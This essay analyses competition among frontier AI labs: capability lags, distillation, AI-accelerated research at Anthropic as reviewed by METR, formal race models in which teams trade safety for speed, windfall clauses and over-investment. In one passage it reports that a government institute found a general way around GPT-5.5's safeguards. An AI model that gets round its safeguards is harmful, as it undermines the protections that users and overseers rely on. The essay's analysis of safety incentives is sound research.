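According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A mathematical model of the race would therefore have a much steadier leader if its players were the two countries rather than individual labs.

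### How capability spreads without a patent

The spread of reasoning models shows how little a lab has to reveal for others to follow. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, but by the end of March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning model, Anthropic and Google had both released their own, and Google's was leading the index. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated version of its reasoning model, R1, which scored about the same as o1 and had weights anyone could download. As in a patent race, competitors learn from a breakthrough that an area of research is workable. DeepSeek also published its method, which gave later followers more to work from.

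Followers can also use less training computation than the leader did. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149.73 in April 2026, almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training V4-Pro took roughly a seventh as much computation as training GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Some of the reduction probably came from better methods available to any lab by then, rather than from imitation.

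Distillation is a more direct form of imitation. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only access to the product, not its weights or trade secrets. The large American labs forbid this in their terms of service, but the ban is hard to enforce against customers who hide their identities. In *AI #193* (November 2026), Zvi called Astra the new favourite target of "massive fraudulent distillation".

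A lab has to sell a model to earn money from it, but every sale also lets a competitor collect the model's answers for distillation, which means training another model on them. If the lab keeps its best model to itself, it protects its lead but gives up that income. Distillation brings the competitor closer to a model that already exists and gives it little help in going further.

People carry knowledge between labs too. In 2025, after the disappointing reception of its Llama 4 models, Meta set up a new lab and hired many of its researchers from competitors. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, scored 154.57 in April 2026, a little more than the best model of four months earlier. Meta's recovery shows that a large company could get back to within a few points of the frontier in about a year. How much the new staff contributed is unclear, because Meta also had a great deal of money and compute.

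### What first place is worth

Zvi reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion but was struggling to raise funds, and Anthropic sold shares to the public that month. Each company would be worth something without the lead, so its total value overstates the prize for being first.

High valuations for several labs at once don't rule out a winner-take-all race. If two labs each had an even chance of winning a prize worth $2.5 trillion, and the loser got nothing, investors who cared only about the average result would value each at $1.25 trillion. The same valuations could also arise if investors expected the labs to share the market.

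Customers' choices are better evidence about the present. In early December 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, but that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5 because Astra had become less useful in many ways as it became more intelligent. One user's preference is weak evidence, but it is consistent with different labs leading in different fields. If one lab is ahead in mathematics and another in software engineering, each can win the customers who care most about that field.

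Prices also suggest how quickly a lead loses value. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Less than three months later, Astra matched it on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents at less than half the cost per task. This suggests that a lab charging a premium for a certain level of performance can expect a rival to offer that performance for much less within about three months.

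A newer model can still cost more than an earlier one. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, two and a half times the price of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Astra scored the same as Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index. It used fewer tokens, but not few enough to offset the higher price, so it cost more to run. Meta, by contrast, was selling a model called Muse Ember for $0.10 per million input tokens, a hundredth of Astra's price, PYMNTS reported. Meta designed it for repetitive work, with a larger model doing the planning.

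In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argued that AI was no longer a winner-take-all market if the top model's edge over the pack had shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent. The percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero, but the gaps in points support him. DeLong also relayed a claim by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the money will go to whoever can build systems that use a customer's data to reproduce and improve its working procedures, not to the companies competing to build the models. Microsoft sells such systems, so Nadella has an interest in people believing this.

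The prize therefore looks more like a stream of extra profit that lasts as long as the lead does than like a lump sum. A lab that expects to be ahead for seven weeks can count on seven weeks of that profit, plus whatever it earns from customers who stay afterwards. The value of a lead depends heavily on how many stay, which the capability indexes don't measure.

### Have the followers dropped out?

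In the step-by-step patent race, a follower that is clearly behind gives up, as some AI companies have. Inflection AI, which released its first model in 2023, largely abandoned the competition in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff.

The larger followers have mostly stayed in the race. Meta spent more after it fell behind, and by September 2026 an updated Muse Spark was about level with Astra on Artificial Analysis's coding index. The case of Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is less clear. Its Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.94 in April 2026, which was less than GPT-5 had scored in August 2025. In *AI #196*, Zvi wrote that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute", meaning rent its data centres to others, which is advice a patent-race theorist might give. He wrote this in November, and SpaceX had not announced any such plan.

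Imitation may explain why followers stay in the race. In the step-by-step model, a firm two steps behind has to pay for both steps itself and learns nothing from the firm ahead. An AI lab can close part of the gap by copying the leader, which costs less than doing all the research itself. It also gets a new chance with each generation of models, and it can sell a cheaper product in the meantime. Outside investors may keep funding its research too. These reasons all depend on the leader staying close enough to catch.

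### When a lead could last

A critic could accept this record and still expect a decisive lead later. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, is the best developed version of this argument. Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and asks when the gap between them becomes self-reinforcing.

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: the quality of their AI technology, the amount of AI at work in their economies, and the hardware to run it. Better technology encourages wider use, which produces experience and data that improve the technology. Better technology and wider use both raise income, which pays for more hardware. But knowledge also spreads, which lets the follower catch up.

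If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the first two gaps decide the outcome. Leaving out some constant terms, their changes per year are

change in technology gap = β × (deployment gap) − a × (technology gap)

change in deployment gap = ρ × (technology gap) − b × (deployment gap).

Here a and b are the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own, while β and ρ measure how strongly each gap widens the other. When a and b are positive, both gaps shrink if a × b is larger than β × ρ and grow if it is smaller.

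Suppose that, on its own, the technology gap would close at 30 percent a year and the deployment gap at 20 percent, so that a × b is 0.06. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is less than a × b, and the gaps eventually shrink by about 4 percent a year. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09, which is more than a × b, and the gaps eventually grow by about 5 percent a year. The lead becomes permanent in the second case only because each gap keeps the other open.

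This is why Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would be sufficient but not necessary for a decisive advantage. In the equations, an intelligence explosion makes the value of *a* negative, so the technology gap grows even if deployment adds nothing to it.

Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, because the leader can't use as much AI as it would like. But if the leader's higher income lets it buy hardware faster than the follower can, the shortage starts to protect its lead.

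Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, the follower caught up. In others, a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance, defined in the report as a hundredfold gap in income. A follower that acted early did much better than one that acted late. It could often delay or prevent a lead built on deployment and investment, but could do little about an intelligence explosion that was already under way.

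The model doesn't transfer directly to labs. It assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it reliably. Its players are whole economies, whose workers can't all move to a rival economy for a higher salary. A lab can also raise money from investors before it has earned any, so its future hardware depends less on its current income.

The constant terms help to interpret the record, though. They represent a boost that the leader gets every year regardless of the gap, for example because it invents more. If followers also catch up at a rate proportional to the gap, the gap settles at a fixed size instead of vanishing. A lag that stays at a few months for years is consistent with this. If a lead were decisive, the lag would keep growing. The open-weight lag has grown from three months to four, but the increase is small, and the two figures cover periods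 of very different lengths, five months and almost three years.

### What the labs' figures on AI-led research show

AI that speeds up AI research is probably the most likely way for a lab to gain a lasting lead, since it would work even if rivals could raise as much money and buy as many chips. Labs have begun to report signs of this. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of its new code, according to a headline in the newsletter *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026).

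The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how fast research moves. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time in a research project, and AI cuts that to zero, the project takes 70 percent as long and research goes about 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the time is spent choosing what to try, waiting for training runs and working out what the results mean. A lab could therefore have AI write all of its code and still be far from an intelligence explosion.

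Two other reports from November 2026 are more direct. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford (2026) relayed evaluators' statement that Anthropic's pace had doubled. In its share sale documents, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The warning deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. But such documents list risks broadly, and "may" commits the company to very little.

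Faster research widens the leader's gap over its rivals only if the leader speeds up more than they do, for instance because nobody else can use its best research model. If every lab doubled its pace, the gaps in points would stay the same and a follower would close them in half the time.

This could show up quickly in the public index. If one lab gained 28 points a year while its rivals gained 14, it would pull ahead by 3.5 points every three months, more than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in October. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI were still tied, so their released models showed no sign of one lab pulling ahead. But Anthropic also had an unreleased model, which outside researchers had used to prove an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing, and the index would not show a lead that existed only inside a lab.

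A slow divergence would be harder to detect. In the worked example where the gaps grow by about 5 percent a year, they take some 13 years to double, so three years of data would look much like data from a race with a stable lag. Also, for most of the period since 2023, people rather than AI did most of the research.

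## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and what labs know about each other

If a lab's lead can exist in unreleased models, its rivals have to decide how careful to be without knowing where they stand. The first formal model of an AI race, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), addressed this problem by comparing three races. Teams know nobody's ability in the first, not even their own; only their own in the second; and everybody's in the third. The first race was the safest, but the paper's formulas don't support a general rule that more information makes a race more dangerous.

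### Speed against safety

The model has n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is enmity, or how much a team loses when another team succeeds, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer the disaster.)

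The value of µ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 2, the best possible team is two points better than the worst, so the worst team can't make up the difference just by dropping its precautions. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the others.

### When teams know nothing

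If no team knows even its own capability, all the teams are in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. To find s, Armstrong and colleagues check whether one team would gain by lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished behind the best of its rivals by less than ε. Every capability is equally likely, so the chance of this is ε/µ. The AI works with probability s whoever wins, so winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, and the expected gain from the cut is therefore

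ε × es/µ.

The cost of the cut is that the team's AI is more likely to cause a disaster, by ε, in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have a probability of 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/µ = 1/n, and

s = µ/(en).

When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, µ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins, and e is enmity, which runs from 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning to 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. If µ/(ne) is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the risk of disaster 60 percent.

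In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the truth, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI or which approach would work.

### When each team knows its own ability

A team now wins only if all its rivals are less capable. A weak team cuts corners on safety because it seldom wins, and so seldom suffers from having an unsafe AI. A strong team usually wins, so it bears most of the extra danger it creates.

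Suppose that safety is proportional to capability, so that s = kx. A team's score is then (1 − k)x. Scores are closer together than capabilities, so a cut of ε lets a team overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. Setting the gain equal to the cost as before gives e(n − 1)k/(1 − k) = 1, and solving for k gives

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, safety is half of capability. If µ is 2, a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25 and wins a quarter of the time, while one with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75 and wins three quarters of the time.

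### When every team knows everything

With full information, only the two most capable teams matter. Let Δ be the gap between their capabilities and s the leader's safety level. The second team can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader therefore chooses the highest s at which overtaking is no better for the second team. At that point s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so

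s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. For example, suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win at just under 0.2, which is better than the nothing it gets from losing. If the leader chooses 0.3, the second team could overtake only by dropping all precautions, and its AI would then be certain to cause a disaster.

In all three versions, the teams create danger by taking risks with safety, but the most capable team still wins, as it would have if every team had been perfectly safe.

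### How the risks compare

The overall risk of disaster is an average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. The formulas give these results:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

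In the top row, each increase in knowledge raises the risk. In the bottom row, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability.

This is because lower enmity has a bigger effect when everything is public. Halving enmity then doubles the leader's safety from Δ to 2Δ, up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability raises its safety by just a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. Winning is worth half as much to that team, but scores are now closer together, so the same cut in safety lets it overtake rivals across a 50% wider range of capabilities.

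According to the formulas, public information is safer than private information whenever µ < e < 1, however many teams there are. But complete ignorance is always at least as safe as either.

When ability matters much more than cutting corners, public information is clearly riskier. With two teams, µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is about 10 percent if capabilities are public and about 1 percent if each team knows only its own. When capabilities are private, a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, which means every team must be weak, and that is unlikely. When they are public, a disaster can happen whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

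Adding teams always increases the risk if capabilities are public. If teams know nothing, adding teams never lowers the risk, which stays at zero until there are more than µ/e teams. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if µ is 1, but lowers it from 2 to 0.5 percent if µ is 6, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend that teams merge, since splitting them up would help only in special circumstances. They also recommend building trust and choosing lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Secrecy might reduce the danger in some races, but they warn that it can also hinder the trust an agreement needs.

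### What a team learns matters more than how much

An average can also be misleading about a particular pair of teams. Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, and the leader's capability is 1.5. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25 percent. If the teams then learn each other's capabilities, and the weaker team's is 1.4, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If the weaker team's capability is 0.2 instead, the leader can be completely safe and still win. In this example, disclosure reduces the risk if the weaker team has less than half the leader's capability, which is true of half of all possible pairs.

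Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a two-player model around these opposing effects. They objected to the original assumptions that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

In Emery and colleagues' model, luck also affects the result, and a parameter m determines how decisive a lead is. As in Gan's formula for arrival dates, each extra unit of lead multiplies a team's odds by the same factor. A team that leads by 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if it is 6 and 99 percent if it is 50. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's. Emery and colleagues suggest that a lead would be less decisive if researchers were searching among many possible routes to advanced AI, and more decisive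 if progress came mainly from using more computing power with known methods.

They found that ignorance is still at least as safe as knowledge. But whether public information is safer than private information depends on m. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information was more dangerous only when m was above about 6.

As luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a team's chances of winning. Teams that know they are far apart in capability therefore soon become more careful, while teams that know they are close still take risks. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't rule out that the rival is close, so it becomes careful more slowly. Luck also adds danger by letting weaker and less careful teams win more often. When capabilities are public, the extra caution outweighs this added danger for most pairs of teams.

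The simulation shows that luck can change the ranking, but it is weaker evidence about how much luck this usually takes, because the example starts with almost equal risks. With the same µ and e and no luck, the original formulas give a risk of 49 percent in both cases.

Nobody has measured m for AI labs. The lead has changed hands often and customers use several labs' models, which suggests that a small lead currently matters little. A lead in automated AI research could matter much more, which would make disclosure riskier.

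### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

Emery and colleagues also let the loser contribute to the risk. Overall safety is a weighted average of both teams' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's. In the original model γ is 1, but it is closer to one half if both teams have powerful systems by the end of the race.

Suppose that neither team knows its capability, luck plays no part, and µ and e are both 1. When only the winner's AI matters, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If γ is one half, each chooses 0.25, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent. Because e = 1, a losing team gets nothing whether or not its own AI causes a disaster, so it has less reason to make that AI safe. Each team also relies partly on the other's precautions. When teams know their capabilities, another problem is that the loser is usually the weaker team, which takes fewer precautions.

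This version describes current AI better. In April 2026, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which seemed almost as good at carrying out a cyberattack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos couldn't stop another lab from releasing a model with similar abilities.

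### Sharing the prize

If enmity makes a race dangerous, firms could reduce that enmity by agreeing to share the prize. In 2020, O'Keefe and others proposed a windfall clause, a promise by firms to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

The winner donates a share τ of the prize and keeps the rest. Firms may not value the causes that receive the money as much as their own profits. Let d be how bad a firm considers the donation on a scale from 0, as good as keeping the money, to 1, as bad as a disaster. Safe AI is then worth 1 − τd to the winner. The loser is worse off than the winner by (1 − τ)e, since both benefit equally from the donation. As a fraction of what the winner gets, the difference is

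e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

and this is the new enmity. If firms pledge half the prize and fully value the causes, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With two teams, µ = 1 and public information, the risk then falls from 67 to 42 percent, as in the last two rows of the table.

Even the leader may want to join the pledge. If it is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, it has a 30 percent chance of succeeding safely. If half the prize is pledged to causes it fully values, its safety level and expected payoff both double to 0.6. If d is 0.4, its expected payoff still rises from 0.3 to 0.38. But if the firms think the donation is as bad as a disaster, the pledge doesn't reduce enmity. A leader so far ahead that it can already be completely safe also has nothing to gain from the pledge.

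Bova and colleagues found that joining an agreement to donate windfall profits is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. To keep any firm from being the only one to sign, they suggest a promise that takes effect only if every competitor joins. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a firm that had won the race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The model also assumes that no firm can earn windfall profits without risking a disaster. If a firm could, some of the donation would cost it money without improving safety.

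### Does safety only slow a lab down?

All these models subtract safety from speed, as though no precaution ever made a product better. Suppose instead that each unit of safety costs only a fraction c of a unit of speed, because some of the same work makes the AI more useful. A team that cuts its safety by ε then gains only cε in score, and the equilibrium without information becomes

s = µ/(cen).

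Halving how much safety slows teams down has the same effect as doubling µ, whatever teams know about capabilities. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, this lowers the risk from 60 to 20 percent if teams know no team's capability, including their own, from 67 to 33 percent if each knows only its own, and from 67 to 45 percent if each knows every team's. Teams have no reason to cut safety if it doesn't slow them down.

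Some safety work does help a lab sell its product. OpenAI planned to have GPT-5.5 refuse worrying cybersecurity requests from ordinary users but allow them from customers it had vetted. OpenAI used these safeguards to justify offering the public a model it might otherwise have had to restrict, as Anthropic restricted Mythos.

But safety helps sales only if customers believe in it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert effort. According to Transformer, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Customers therefore had to rely mostly on OpenAI's word, and a competitor with better safeguards would have struggled to prove it.

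Customers can't see other precautions, such as monitoring what a model does inside the lab, and these fit the original assumption better. But even a delay for testing may not slow research much. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes how labs first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months while they test and improve them. During this time the lab gives up sales but can already use the model for research. To represent this, a mathematical model of the race would need to separate lost income from lost speed. A lab that is short of money might mind the lost income more.

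### What a lab can see of its rivals

Labs know more about each other than the private version of the model assumes, but less than the public version assumes. Rivals can test an AI model once it is released, but scores such as Epoch AI's are uncertain, so labs may see that two models are close without being sure which is better. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing that they are close is enough to make teams reckless.

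Labs also publish their own assessments. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that OpenAI and Google have released data on how AI performs in their own research work, while Anthropic has published less detail. He concludes from OpenAI's data that the length of real tasks its AI could reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. A competitor relying on those forecasts might have overestimated OpenAI's lead.

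Some information gets out without the lab's consent. Transformer cited a leak involving Mythos in April 2026 as a sign that Anthropic's security was not good enough for a model with such dangerous abilities. Researchers who change employers, as many did when Meta hired from its competitors in 2025, know how good their old lab's unreleased models were when they left. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this they pass on, and the knowledge soon goes out of date because the best models change every few months.

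### Inside Anthropic

Unreleased models are the hardest part of a lab's work to observe. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, Anthropic used an early version of Mythos internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Fudenberg and Koh show that longer delays of this kind make it harder for labs to restrain each other. Published safety documents can also lag behind the models a lab is using. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report for February 2026 covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so its conclusions did not apply to Mythos.

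METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later had a much closer look when it worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It published its report on November 5. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model, and it interviewed about 15 staff members. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, one of the unreleased models had finished training in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The forecasts also suggest that a lab in 2026 knew far more about its own prospects than the teams in the no-information version of the race.

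METR found that on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, the company's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

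Including the unreleased models changes the overall picture more than the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by the public models alone, Mythos could pass for a one-off jump, with progress otherwise no faster than before, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. He adds that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If well-informed outsiders could be so wrong, rival labs may have been too, although they could at least compare Anthropic with themselves.

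Even a short delay in releasing a model can hide a significant lead. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a lab would gain about 1.6 points in six weeks. At 1.9 times that pace, it would gain about 3 points, as much as the whole gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in October. This estimate is rough because METR used a different index, but it suggests that the public ranking of the top three labs may be a poor guide to which has the best internal model.

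METR cautioned that the true speed-up for well-specified tasks might be closer to 1.3 or 3, and that its index may exaggerate progress because it uses tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up in October to AI, with great uncertainty. In informal polls, staff thought that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. Individual productivity differs from the pace of the whole company, and staff put little effort into their answers.

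Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

His explanation points to a difference the models leave out. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, information means knowledge of how capable a rival is, and it changes only how much risk a team is willing to take. Knowing how the rival achieved those capabilities also makes a team more capable. That knowledge might bring a distant follower close enough to start a dangerous contest, even in a race where knowing the size of the gap would have made everyone safer.

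METR's public report mostly gave rivals knowledge of the first kind. Whether that was good for safety depends on what they already believed. A lab that thought it was level with Anthropic and learned that it was far behind might stop cutting corners on safety to try to win. A lab that thought it was far ahead and learned that Anthropic was catching up would have more reason to cut corners.

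## Spending contests, and who pays for frontier AI

Labs also compete by outspending each other, and the largest sums go on data centres and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expected to make capital investments of about $700 billion in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper on over-investment. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, put the five companies' AI investment at over $1 trillion for 2025 and 2026 together in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, and warned that this investment was outpacing their earnings.

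Only some of these companies are frontier labs. Meta and Alphabet's Google train frontier models themselves, while OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their compute from cloud companies. A race model in which each lab pays for its own effort leaves out who provides the money and what they want in return.

### A contest for a few dominant positions

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, models the AI boom as a winner-take-most contest. Firms compete for a few dominant positions, commit money early to get a head start, and raise some of it through debt and investments in one another. They invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount in a conservative baseline, and about three times the efficient amount where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in fewer extra sales.

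A simpler contest shows where the excess comes from. Suppose the labs' total revenue is 20 times the square root of their total spending, and each lab's share of revenue equals its share of spending. Two labs that planned together would spend a total of 100 and bring in 200 in revenue, because each further unit of spending would add less than one unit of revenue.

If the labs compete, they spend more than 100 in total. When each has spent 50, a lab that spends one more unit raises its own revenue by 1.5. Total revenue rises by only 1, and the other 0.5 comes out of the rival's revenue. Each lab therefore keeps spending until the total reaches 225.

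| | Joint plan | Two competing labs | Four competing labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 100 | 225 | 306 |
| Total revenue | 200 | 300 | 350 |
| Surplus | 100 | 75 | 44 |
| Surplus if revenue is half as high | 0 | −75 | −131 |

Two competing labs spend 2.25 times as much as they would under a joint plan. If revenue rose with the fourth root of spending instead of the square root, they would spend 3.4 times as much. Demand would then be less elastic, so labs would have to cut prices further to sell more, and a lab that expanded would take more of its extra revenue from its rival. Rungcharoenkitkul's estimates also rise when demand is less elastic, although they come from a more complicated model in which firms act over time.

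Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates that model to company accounts and disclosed deals. These data cover what firms have invested, borrowed and promised each other, but the efficient amount of investment has to come from the model. That amount depends heavily on assumptions about demand, as the jump from 1.5 to three shows. The factor of 1.5 is therefore weaker evidence than its basis in real accounts might suggest.

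### Why larger booms end in deeper busts

The bottom row of the table shows part of the reason. Labs that have spent 100 break even if revenue is half what they expected, while labs that have spent 225 lose 75. A smaller shortfall, of just over a quarter, is also enough to make the larger boom unprofitable.

The BIS ran a similar comparison with a version of Rungcharoenkitkul's model. In the first scenario, AI delivers the expected revenue. In the second, productivity is half as high and some of the financing collapses. As firms commit more, the sector's surplus shrinks, and it can become negative in the second scenario.

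Debt makes the losses worse because AI hardware has few other uses, and if demand is lower than expected across the industry, the likely buyers of a failed company's chips will also be short of money. *The AI investment race* cites a well-known 1992 paper on this problem by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny.

Suppose that a company's chips cost 100 and their resale value falls to 60. If the company borrowed 30, it can repay its lenders and still have 30 left. If it borrowed 70, it can't repay them even by selling everything, and its sale pushes chip prices down further, which may force other companies to sell. Early commitment makes such a bust more likely because companies order chips before they know how much customers will pay.

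AI investment is shifting toward debt. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, expected firms to fund more of their investment with debt and less with cash from their existing businesses, and private lenders to play a rapidly growing part. They judged the risks to the economy and financial stability to be moderate, as long as AI firms met high earnings expectations. By July, another BIS bulletin, *AI and the global economy* (2026), described the boom as "increasingly debt-financed".

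The BIS compares the AI boom with canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Each involved a real technological breakthrough and ended in a recession. The examples show that a technology's usefulness doesn't protect investors from losses, but they can't be used to estimate how often booms end badly, because all four did.

### What customers gain

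Spending that is excessive for investors may still be good for society. BIS's scenarios measure the surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt service. If a customer pays 20 for a service it values at 50, that measure leaves out the customer's gain of 30.

This can reverse the conclusion. In the square-root example, if every customer pays the same price and buys only what is worth at least that price, the compute is worth twice as much to customers as they pay for it. The best amount of spending for labs and customers together is then 400. Two competing labs spend 225, which is more than is best for the labs alone but still less than 400. Labs and customers together gain 375 from that spending, compared with 300 under the labs' joint plan.

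The reply works only if the spending produces something customers can use. If half of the 225 duplicates a rival's research, or trains models that few people use because a better one came out a week earlier, the combined gain falls to about 199 and the joint plan would be better. Nobody has measured how much of the frontier labs' spending is wasted in these ways, but they train many models with similar abilities. Rungcharoenkitkul compares investment with the socially efficient level, so how strong the reply is also depends on how much of the customers' gain the model already counts.

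The effects of a spending boom also depend on how it is financed. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that innovation-driven bubbles can bring real benefits if they are financed with equity. Shareholders may lose heavily, but policymakers have little reason to worry unless the boom relies on bank credit or encourages too much risk elsewhere. An opinion piece on interest.co.nz notes that the American railway boom and the 1990s telecom boom wiped out creditors and shareholders, even though the technology was transformative. Customers can therefore still benefit from a boom after its investors have lost their money.

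None of these calculations includes the possibility of an AI disaster. If more spending made a disaster more likely, including that risk would lower the efficient amount of spending, because a disaster could harm customers as well as labs.

### Spending more than a lab earns

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) argues that AI investment can rationally run far ahead of revenue, because investing heavily is the dominant choice for any large firm. A dominant choice is best whatever the others do, like confessing in the prisoner's dilemma. But heavy spending isn't dominant in the basic contest. With a prize of 100, the best reply to a rival that spends 64 is to spend only 16, and the best reply to a rival that spends 100 or more is to spend nothing.

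Goswami could still be right about companies that have a profitable business to protect. If a company would lose its search business or its cloud customers by falling behind in AI, investing heavily might be best whatever its rivals did. A lab with no such business would have more reason to give up if its rivals spent enough.

Another reason to spend ahead of revenue is that labs, unlike firms in a patent race, earn money during the race. Suppose every dollar a lab spends on compute brings in 40 cents from customers, whether or not the lab wins. Each dollar of compute then has a net cost of 60 cents. In the basic contest, two labs would each spend 41.7 instead of 25, but their net cost would still be 25 each. Revenue that a lab would earn without spending more doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't make extra compute cheaper, although it may help a lab that can't borrow.

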